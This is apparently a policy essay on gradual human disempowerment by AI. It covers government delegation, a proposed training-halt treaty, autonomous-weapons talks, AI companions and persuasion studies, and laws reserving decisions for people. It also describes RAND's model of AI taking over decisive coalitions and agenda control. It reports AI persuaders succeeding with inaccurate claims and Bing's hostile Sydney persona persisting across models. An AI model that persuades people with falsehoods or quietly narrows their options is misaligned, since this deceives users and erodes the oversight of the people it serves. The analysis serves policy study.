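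Albania appeared to go further in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an assistant on the government's online services portal, as a minister for public procurement. He said it would gradually take over decisions on tenders and make them free of corruption. Legally, Rama is in charge of Diella, because the president's decree made him responsible for setting it up and for how it works. If Diella did choose the winners, procurement officials would lose their discretion, and whoever wrote its instructions would gain it. That could reduce bribery in the lower ranks but make a corrupt instruction from the top far more valuable.

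In January 2026, Medicare, the US public health insurer for older Americans, began a trial in six states in which technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments before doctors provide them. Only a licensed clinician may refuse a request. But the companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves when treatment doesn't go ahead. The clinicians who make the final decision therefore work for firms that profit from refusals, and this payment arrangement is probably more important than the software.

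Armed forces mostly delegate to decision-support software, which sorts intelligence, proposes targets and suggests plans. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. "AI-directed" is a rival's description, and Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces, said that AI helped them sift large amounts of data in seconds but that people would always decide what to shoot and when. Both accounts could be true, because an officer who approves targets from a list has formal authority over each strike even though the software that made the list has already ruled out most of the alternatives.

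A dispute in early 2026 showed how one government reacted when a developer tried to limit delegation. The US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, already used Anthropic's model Claude on classified networks and wanted its suppliers to permit any lawful use. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on the mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, saying current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The department replied that it had no plans to use AI for either purpose, but that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful operations. At the end of February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic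 challenged the government's actions in court.

The department's position is reasonable in one respect, since an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how an army fights. But the law doesn't ban autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" leaves the decision with the department. Competition between suppliers also made it easier to punish a company that held out. A training treaty would not have settled the dispute, but one of Anthropic's objections would have lasted longer. If models stopped improving, a company could go on saying that they were too unreliable to choose whom to kill.

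In all of these cases, software is taking over the work that comes before a decision, such as drafting, sorting and recommending, but a person or a cabinet still makes the final decision. None of them shows a government that no longer needs its officials.

### How a training treaty could calm the rivalry

Governments feel pressure to delegate partly because of the AI systems they expect their rivals to have next year. An army that fears a sudden advance by the other side has a reason to deploy its own systems before testing them properly. A verified halt would remove that reason, at least for systems that depend on new frontier models. It would also give commanders several years to learn where the existing models fail.

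The inspections might matter as much as the halt. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese inspectors would work in each other's datacentres, and once governments were used to this, they could go on to negotiate about how they use AI. Nuclear arms control developed in this way. The first agreement on strategic weapons, SALT I in 1972, limited missile launchers, and each side checked the other by satellite. The 1991 START treaty also limited warheads and allowed on-site inspections.

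But the trust did not last, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes this mainly to Russia's war in Ukraine and to American worries about China's growing arsenal. So decades of inspections did not protect the agreement from a war that had little to do with it, or from the buildup of a country outside it.

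### How it could move the rivalry instead

A treaty that bans one kind of competition may push governments into another. As an invented example, suppose a country spends $100 billion a year on AI, with $60 billion for training new models and $40 billion for using them, and a treaty then cuts training to $10 billion. If the country is still as worried about its rival and keeps spending $100 billion, it will spend $90 billion on use, more than twice as much as before. Spending on use falls only if the treaty reassures the country enough that its total drops below $50 billion. The treaty therefore has to reassure governments a great deal before it slows delegation.

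The money would not move so easily. Ministries reorganise slowly whatever their budget, and a researcher who trains models may not be much use to a tax office. Computing power, however, would move almost at once, because the army or the police could use chips freed from training to run existing models, which MIRI's draft allows.

Unilateral restrictions have already had a similar effect. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, points out that American controls on advanced chips did not stop China's progress. Beijing put money into domestic alternatives, and within a year the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips of a kind the controls were meant to prevent. But China had not agreed to those controls, and a government may respond differently to a treaty it helped to write.

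Arms control treaties are closer evidence, and three of them left an obvious gap.

| Agreement | What it limited | What it left open | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleships and aircraft carriers | The number of cruisers, if none exceeded 10,000 tons | All five signatories built cruisers close to 10,000 tons |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests | The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it |
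| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers | The number of warheads on each missile | Both sides fitted missiles with several warheads, and added thousands |

The cruisers are the clearest example of displacement, because the ships cluster just below the treaty's size limit. SALT I is weaker evidence, because the United States had started to put several warheads on its missiles in 1970, two years before the agreement, and would probably have continued without it. The test ban achieved the main goal of many of its supporters by reducing radioactive fallout, even though the development of new weapons continued underground. A frontier limit could similarly succeed in preventing superintelligence while governments competed harder with the models they were allowed to use.

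Governments later closed some of the gaps in arms treaties. Britain, the United States and Japan limited their cruisers in 1930, eight years after the Washington treaty, and START limited warheads nineteen years after SALT I. A similar delay would matter more for AI. A ministry that had spent nineteen years replacing its officials with AI would no longer have the staff to do the work without it, whereas a navy could scrap its surplus cruisers and be much as it was before.

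Which effect would be stronger probably depends on why a government delegates. If it delegates because it fears a rival's next model, a treaty should help. If it wants cheaper administration or more obedient staff, a treaty would change nothing, because existing models offer both. If it wants an advantage in a war it expects soon, a treaty might make things worse, because using existing AI faster would be one of the few ways left to get ahead. To prevent that, governments would need rules on delegation itself, which they have tried to agree on for weapons.

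### Human control of nuclear weapons

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser called it the first such statement by the two countries (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point.

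The statement covers only one decision and includes no way to verify compliance. It doesn't cover the systems that detect an attack, judge how serious it is and list the possible responses, so a leader could control the launch while relying on software for everything they know about the situation. The Straits Times cites Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments can't use the same words for different degrees of autonomy. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) also calls for agreements that turn the principle into operational safeguards.

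Neither government has done much about this. No official talks on the subject followed the 2024 statement, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno (2026), which summarised a *New York Times* investigation. Hilotin (2026) reports in *'No winners in nuclear war'* that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks at Shenzhen in November 2026, but according to Actualno they did not mention AI's role in nuclear weapons.

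The investigation, which covered more than 100 studies by Chinese researchers, also explains why the principle may become harder to keep. Some of the researchers fear that American AI could help find and destroy China's missiles before China could use them. Others warn that AI could speed up American decisions in a crisis and leave rivals less time to respond. A government with these fears has a reason to prepare to launch faster, which would give the person in charge less time to think. A frontier limit would probably not prevent this, because software that spots missile launchers in satellite pictures can be far smaller than the models the limit covers.

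Still, the principle has survived a change of American president, and the rule on major military actions that Trump and Xi accepted in 2026 extends it. Perry World House thinks AI in nuclear weapons may offer more room for cooperation than other areas of AI or nuclear policy. One reason, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, is that a rule requiring people to authorise lethal force is useful even to a military whose rivals ignore it, since a system that escalates without permission endangers its owner first. A pause in AI development, the Institute argues, requires each side to give up an advantage and trust the other to do the same.

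That argument is convincing for nuclear weapons, because no government wants software to start a nuclear war, but it is less convincing for small drones. The enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, and a drone that picks its own target keeps working without it. An army that insists on an operator therefore loses drones that its opponent would not lose, so it does depend on the other side following the same rule.

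### The talks on autonomous weapons

The negotiations in Geneva on weapons that can select and attack targets without human control are evidence of this. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts booby traps and laser weapons. At the convention's previous review conference, in December 2021, Russia, the United States and others blocked a mandate for a treaty, and governments sent the subject back to a group of experts, as Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported. Governments did reaffirm principles from 2019 under which people must remain responsible for the use of these weapons at all times, but this is a weaker requirement than control, because a commander can be responsible for a strike he didn't choose.

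The next review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with another compromise. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a text. After some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", the conference replaced it with "develop", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. A group of government experts now has two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

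Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty remains possible. But in the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), activists say that drones able to strike on their own are already in use in some conflicts, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, complains that governments have settled for talking for the fourteenth year. The campaigners have a point, since the previous conference also ended by sending the matter to experts, though the new mandate at least calls for a text.

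Supporters could leave the convention and write a treaty among willing states, as governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, though it made the mines much less acceptable. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would bind the countries that need it least, and the armies furthest ahead with these weapons would stay outside, at least at first.

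Even so, the rules under discussion would directly affect a government's need for soldiers. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. Such a rule would keep a person in a position to refuse an order, which no limit on AI training would do. But the convention governs armed conflict, so it would not stop a police force from using the same weapons against protesters at home.

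## AI in culture and personal life

Whether a government has to accept limits on its police or its weapons depends partly on what its citizens believe and are willing to demand. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could also lose influence over culture, which they define broadly to include beliefs, habits and values as well as art and media. They explain how culture changes using terms from evolutionary theory.

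### Why ideas have needed people

Ideas compete, and those that people keep copying survive. Some spread because they help whoever adopts them, as recipes, crafts and ways of settling disputes do. Others spread because they exploit psychological weaknesses or because somebody imposes them. Until now, every idea has needed people to hold it and pass it on. Communities whose beliefs did them serious harm tended to lose out to others, and their beliefs declined with them. Kulveit and colleagues think this has limited how harmful ideas could become, though they admit that the protection was far from perfect. It can also be slow, as it was in Germany, where the Nazis killed millions of people in their twelve years in power.

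Printing presses and cameras changed how ideas travelled, but people still had to supply the ideas and take them up. AI could remove that limit, because software can now write a message, choose who sees it and answer the replies. If machines both supplied ideas and took them up, an ideology could keep spreading after it had ruined the people who believed in it.

Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data for later models. Even models from other companies, such as Llama 3.1, will now adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. This shows that models can preserve a cultural pattern nobody meant to keep. But Sydney still depended on people, who spread it because they found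 it entertaining.

### Why people adopt these systems

AI can affect culture by producing what people read and hear, by acting as a companion or adviser, or by making choices on a person's behalf. A manufacturer that refuses to automate may go out of business, but people face no comparable financial risk if they avoid chatbots. They use them mostly because they like them. A chatbot can offer what feels like unlimited patience and affection, which few friends have. The platforms that offer these services compete for users' time, so they have a reason to make them as engaging as possible.

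Refusing to use AI also puts people at a disadvantage, which grows as others adopt it. Someone whose friends share AI-made jokes and arrange their evenings through AI assistants will miss some of the jokes and be left out of some of the plans. Kulveit and colleagues expect that parts of culture might eventually be accessible only through AI, much as people need lawyers to deal with the legal system.

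In the layoff trap, every firm would have preferred less automation, so an agreement would have given all of them something they wanted. Many people with AI companions don't want such an agreement, and it is less clear that they are losing anything. Kulveit and colleagues concede that a world full of AI companions and AI-made entertainment is not obviously bad in itself, but they object that people would be much less able to steer culture, including when it develops in harmful ways.

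### Text and music

Estimates of how much of the web AI has written differ widely. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran an AI detector on 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026 for the Pew Research Center. They found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of the pages, and in over a third of those published since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages in many languages, dating from 2019 to 2026, and put the AI-generated share at about 24% in August 2026. They found that this share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then.

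The gap probably comes from the methods. Pew reported the share of pages that a single detector flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues used two detectors and corrected for pages they missed or wrongly flagged. Language doesn't explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. Estimates for new articles alone are higher still. The marketing firm Graphite classed 49.9% of English-language articles published in early 2026 as mainly AI-generated, according to Search Engine Journal.

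AI text has spread fastest on websites that probably have little influence over public opinion, although it is growing everywhere. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many important sites link to them. In the top group, which includes Harvard and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the lowest group, made up of small businesses, local clubs and personal sites. Pew found signs of AI in only about 1% of pages on American government and university domains.

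The gap between what AI produces and what people choose is even larger in music. The streaming service Deezer estimated that AI made 10% of the tracks it received each day in January 2025, according to Tweakers' *Deezer*. By June 2026, it was receiving nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Over half of all new uploads to Deezer are AI*. Yet these tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams, and Deezer judged up to 85% of their streams in 2025 to be fraudulent. If that share still held, genuine listening to AI music could be less than half a percent of all streams.

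In one kind of streaming fraud, software composes a song and the uploader fakes the listening to collect royalties. This is a small example of culture that doesn't need a human audience. But people still run the scheme and human subscribers still fund it, so it is far from an ideology that machines sustain by themselves.

Listeners aren't good at noticing AI music. In *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, Wendel (2026) reports that 74% of streaming users in eight countries believed they had no fully AI-made tracks in their playlists. Among more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, about 57% had at least one. These figures come from different groups of people, and one track in a long playlist is not much. Deezer also licenses its detection software to others, so it benefits from concern about the problem. Still, many people have adopted AI music without deciding to.

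### Companions

People who use an AI companion usually know that it is software and come back anyway. Nearly three in four American teenagers had tried one by 2025, according to a Common Sense Media survey cited in The Straits Times' *‘Like my lover’*. A Chinese research centre surveyed more than 8,500 minors that year, and over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI, not with real people, according to *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) by Xinhua, the state news agency. These answers may reflect a passing mood, and they don't show how the children spend their time.

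*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented personalities. It surveyed 1,182 people and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, those who used the chatbots more intensively spent less time with other people in person, which was in turn associated with lower well-being. The link between chatbot use and in-person contact was modest (a standardised coefficient of −0.17), and the indirect association with well-being through that contact was tiny (−0.02).

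Zhang and colleagues interpret this as time with a chatbot replacing time with friends. But they measured human contact only in the second survey, so people who were already losing touch with friends may have turned to the chatbot. They also lost track of 63% of the original group. About a quarter of those they reached had stopped using Character.AI, which suggests that many people can give it up.

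*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial that avoided self-selection by assigning 183 people to either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships, and four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. These results are somewhat reassuring about the average person, but three weeks is short, and people who seek out a companion may respond differently from people told to use one. Participants who wanted social connection treated the chatbot as more human, and those who treated it as more human reported a larger effect on their dealings with others.

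The evidence that people lose skills by relying on AI is weaker. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told CBS News that people who stop practising a skill because an agent does it for them will lose it and be unable to step in when the agent fails. She recommends "strategic friction", meaning points where a person has to do part of the work. Her prediction is plausible, but she gave no measurements to support it.

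### Persuasion

AI that many people consult for advice can change their minds as well as keep them company. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), ran four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or to AI. A control group chatted with AI about a neutral topic.

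| Persuader | Shift in opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead over this group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

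In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group, and AI increased it by about 21 pence.

AI was more persuasive because it produced more material. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were telling them falsehoods.

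Most of the effect faded. Participants in the opinion experiments who answered again five to ten months later had kept 1.9 points of an original 12.9-point shift, though the human persuaders' effect had vanished. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect. The participants were also paid volunteers, and few voters would spend 14 minutes talking to a political chatbot.

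Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap AI persuasion could help small charities compete with rich ones. The companies that supply the AI could also gain influence, even if every campaign had equal access, because they could decide which positions their models argue for.

### Assistants that choose for people

Companies have started to sell assistants that manage a person's daily life, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to increasingly select, interpret and personalise the culture people encounter. People deliberately steer the economy partly through what they choose to buy, and an assistant can take over those choices even if it follows every instruction. For example, someone might ask an assistant to order the week's groceries and approve the basket with a glance. Shops would then compete to rank well with the assistant, as musicians and writers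 already adapt to recommendation algorithms. The customer would keep formal authority over the purchase, but the software and whoever designed it would have much of the real authority.

This route is the least well documented of the three. People have long let supermarkets and newspaper editors narrow their choices, so the loss of control would depend on how many decisions a person makes through one assistant and how easily they could change its priorities.

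### What a halt in training would change

A halt would leave most of the AI behind these results in use. The persuasion study used already released models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The AI text on the web, the AI music on Deezer and the companions on Character.AI also come from existing systems. If AI text kept spreading at its recent rate with no better models, it would appear on half of all web pages in a little over three years.

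Limits on frontier AI matter less here than in most jobs, because a companion can become more appealing without becoming much cleverer. Under MIRI's draft, a platform could retrain an existing model on its users' conversations to keep them talking for longer, without permission, if the computation stayed below 10^22 FLOP. AI's persuasive advantage comes largely from speed, and running a model fast takes chips, which a halt might make more plentiful.

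A halt on new frontier models would have the almost immediate benefit of largely stopping each generation of models from passing its habits on to the next. Those habits carry over because much of the text on the web ends up as training data, which is also how the Sydney persona survived.

The best argument for a ceiling is that it could prevent kinds of AI that don't exist yet. Kulveit and colleagues fear systems that could reliably override people's judgement, or entertainment far more compelling than today's social media. Present models can shift an opinion by about 13 points, but most of that shift wears off. If a treaty held AI near that level, people would still be able to change their minds back.

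A ceiling would also give people time to develop what Kulveit and colleagues call cultural "antibodies", like the wariness that societies slowly developed towards spam and social media. There are signs of this in music. The Ipsos survey found that 80% of people want labels on AI music. Deezer keeps such tracks out of its recommendations, and it plans to let users exclude them from searches by the end of 2026 (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). AI music might well become easier to detect if models stopped changing.

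But labels may not be enough. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. Wariness also does little to protect users of AI companions, because they already know they are talking to an AI and many don't want to resist its influence. China has chosen to regulate these companions.

### China's rules on human-like AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the rules in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that imitate a human personality to provide "sustained emotional interaction". The exceptions include customer service, workplace assistants and educational tools, as long as these don't involve such interaction (Chen, 2026, *Are we human?*).

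According to Xinhua, providers must remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, intervene when they detect signs of dependency, and have a procedure for users in extreme distress. The Indian Express' *Why AI ‘girlfriends’, virtual companions may no longer be accessible in China* explains that they may not offer virtual partners to minors and need a guardian's consent to serve children under 14. They also may not train models on sensitive conversations, a practice MIRI's draft would not prohibit.

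The largest companies responded by removing features. Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao dropped its custom personas in June. Alibaba's Qwen switched off its human-like agents on 10 July and its other agents five days later. ByteDance's Doubao, which has over 300 million monthly users, did the same on 15 July, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*. The streaming service NetEase Cloud Music announced that it would close its companion app. Some users mourned in public. One said online that her companion of more than two years was "like my family, like my lover".

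The companies removed more than the rules seem to require, since users had also built tutors and work assistants with these features. Removing everything was probably easier than working out which agents had become emotional companions. But Doubao's notice pointed users to a separate companion app, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*. Some of the demand may have moved there, where ByteDance can apply the reminders and age checks to a smaller group. There are no figures yet on whether people spend less time with AI companions or more with one another.

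The rules show that a government can restrict an existing use of AI within three months of announcing the restriction, without regulating the models themselves. This was easier because a few companies run the most popular services. Enforcement would be harder against people who run an open model on their own computers or use a service based abroad.

The same rules forbid digital characters from producing content that incites subversion of state power. The state has therefore taken over some of the companies' control of what the companions may say, and the users who lost their companions had little influence over either the companies or the state.

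## Rules that reserve decisions for people

China's rules on AI companions restrict what the software may do. Legislators elsewhere have more often left the software unrestricted and required a person to make, or at least check, the decision. These duties apply to deployers, whom a training treaty does not cover, and to existing models as well as new ones.

### The European right to a human decision

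The best-known rule is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

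A company could try to get around a rule against decisions made solely by software by having a clerk press a button. European data protection authorities ruled this out in 2018 guidance that requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the outcome. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic.

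The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a less obvious way around Article 22 in December 2023. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decisions. If the court had agreed, Article 22 would have applied to neither of them, because a person took part in the bank's decision and SCHUFA made no decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

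The ruling is useful because under it a decision counts as automated if software determined the result, even if a person signed the letter. But Article 22 covers only decisions about individuals. It doesn't require a person to be involved when a company's software chooses suppliers or sets prices, or when a ministry's software drafts regulations. Governments can also withdraw the protection. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act of 2025 confines the general ban to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For other decisions, companies need only offer safeguards such as human review on request.

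### The AI Act and its delay

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit, education, public benefits and policing. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), these overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily), interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system.

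Article 14 requires that people be able to override a system, but a deployer can comply even if nobody ever does. The European Commission has tried to make sure the ability is real. Its draft guidelines state that adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't in fact overturn the output.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In July the EU postponed most of them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The delay may have a lasting effect because, under the Act as first written, a high-risk system that a private firm puts into service before the start date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. A frontier limit could make this exemption more important, because firms would have fewer reasons to redesign systems built on frozen models. The Act also exempts military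 uses, so it doesn't cover the decisions at issue in the talks on autonomous weapons.

### California's law on firing

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the "No Robo Bosses Act" on 30 September 2026. From July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer can't use output that the reviewer finds misleading or can't corroborate, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied on software. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of timecard software that reports an employee for chronic absence when his file shows he was on protected leave.

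The law is weaker than its sponsors first intended. In October 2025, Newsom vetoed a broader version that also covered hiring and promotion, complaining that it burdened businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", as HR Dive reported. Legislators then amended the new bill eight times between March and August 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026). An early analysis for the California Legislature describes a duty to investigate independently whenever software assisted a decision, but in a later analysis the duty applies only to employers that "primarily" rely on the software. The final version lets the reviewer corroborate the output with the same information the system used. A reviewer who checks a score against the data that produced it will usually agree with it, unless the data are plainly wrong.

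Employers also have some room to avoid the duty by claiming that the software only assisted a manager. Although the law protects employees from dismissal by software, employers can still replace them with it. A companion law requires only that official notices of mass layoffs disclose when automation caused them. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed both laws because of the cost of compliance, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Another new law bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, though AI can still advise, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

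### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained how someone can keep formal authority, the right to decide, while real authority passes to somebody else. Their model has a manager and a subordinate who can each find out which project is best. If the manager finds out, she chooses. If only the subordinate does, she approves his proposal because she has no better information.

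The same reasoning applies when the subordinate is software. Let E be the probability that the manager studies a case well enough to judge it herself, and e the probability that the software has a proposal ready. Let α be the probability that this proposal is as good for her as her own choice would have been. A good decision is worth 1 to her, and studying cases costs her cE²/2, so each extra bit of study costs more than the last. Her expected payoff is

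E + (1 − E) × e × α − cE²/2

which is highest when E = (1 − αe)/c. The software effectively decides whenever she hasn't studied the case and it has a proposal, which happens with probability (1 − E) × e.

Suppose α is 0.9 and c is 1. If the software has a proposal in half of all cases, the manager studies 55% of them, and the software effectively decides about 23%. If it has a proposal in 95% of cases, she studies only 14.5%, and the software effectively decides 81%. Her formal authority is the same in both situations, and she checks less because that is the best use of her time. If a heavier workload then doubles c, she studies about 7%, and the software effectively decides 88%.

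A frontier limit would keep new models from raising e and α, but both may already be high for routine paperwork, and better software could raise them further. The limit would not affect c, which depends on how many cases an employer gives each manager.

The software's proposals may also reflect its developer's priorities. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, tested how readily commercial models and an openly released one change their business advice when circumstances change. Alignment training, which teaches a model values such as honesty and avoiding harm, made the open model much less likely to reverse a recommendation, even when the context gave it a legitimate reason to. The training also changed whose interests the model ranked first. A company that uses such a model can't remove these trained preferences by writing better instructions, so managers who approve its advice may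 pass authority to the developer without noticing. Some of this rigidity is desirable, since the same training makes a model refuse to help with fraud.

### A way to measure the loss

Laws such as Article 14 cover whether a person can intervene in a particular system. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, try to measure how much of an institution's decision-making is still done by people. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question by agreeing. It is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. They propose to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

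In a hypothetical committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition. There are ten such coalitions, all made up entirely of people. Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways AI can change this.

The first is disenfranchisement, in which people lose their place in the decision. If software takes over the work of two members and the committee shrinks to three, any two can decide. The coalitions are still made up of people, but there are fewer coalitions and fewer people have a say.

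The second is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems join the group that decides. If four AI systems join the original five people, a majority is five votes out of nine. Of the 126 minimal coalitions, only one, all five people together, contains no AI. If the AI systems are copies of one model and always vote alike, they need only one person's vote to win, so the people must be unanimous to defeat them. Six AI systems could outvote all the people.

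The third is agenda control. Suppose software narrows a list of twenty suppliers to three before the five people vote. The people still cast every vote, as in the original committee, but the software alone has ruled out seventeen suppliers. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the subtlest of the three, because people wouldn't know about the options the software left out.

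In the model, the process ends when a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That coalition could be an AI system in charge of everything, but it could also be a small group of people ruling without AI, so it matters who is in the coalition as well as how many coalitions there are. The mathematics doesn't show that the end state is permanent, but Boudreaux gives practical reasons to think it would be: AI systems would have to hand power back, people might have lost the skill to use it, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be expensive.

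His warning signs are easier to observe than coalitions. He suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision one system handles. The trend matters most, because each step may be reasonable on its own. RAND is working on "agency audits" that would assess these effects when a new model comes out. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as military decisions and critical infrastructure. A treaty could in principle adopt these minimums.

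An override rate is hard to interpret by itself, however. If reviewers override a system less and less, they may have stopped paying attention, or the system may have improved. A high rate can also reflect habit. A 2006 review of research on hospital prescribing software found that clinicians dismissed 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts, partly because so many were irrelevant. To tell judgement from habit, an auditor has to know which recommendations were wrong.

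### What reviewers do with AI advice

Researchers can test whether people catch an AI system's mistakes by planting errors in its advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right and the most experienced 46%. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists probably did worse than they would have without the advice.

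Teaching people about AI doesn't remove the problem. In a trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 doctors who had all completed a course on using AI. Half saw advice from ChatGPT with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and the others saw advice without the errors. The doctors who saw the errors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 85%. The trial was small, and doctors might be more careful with real patients.

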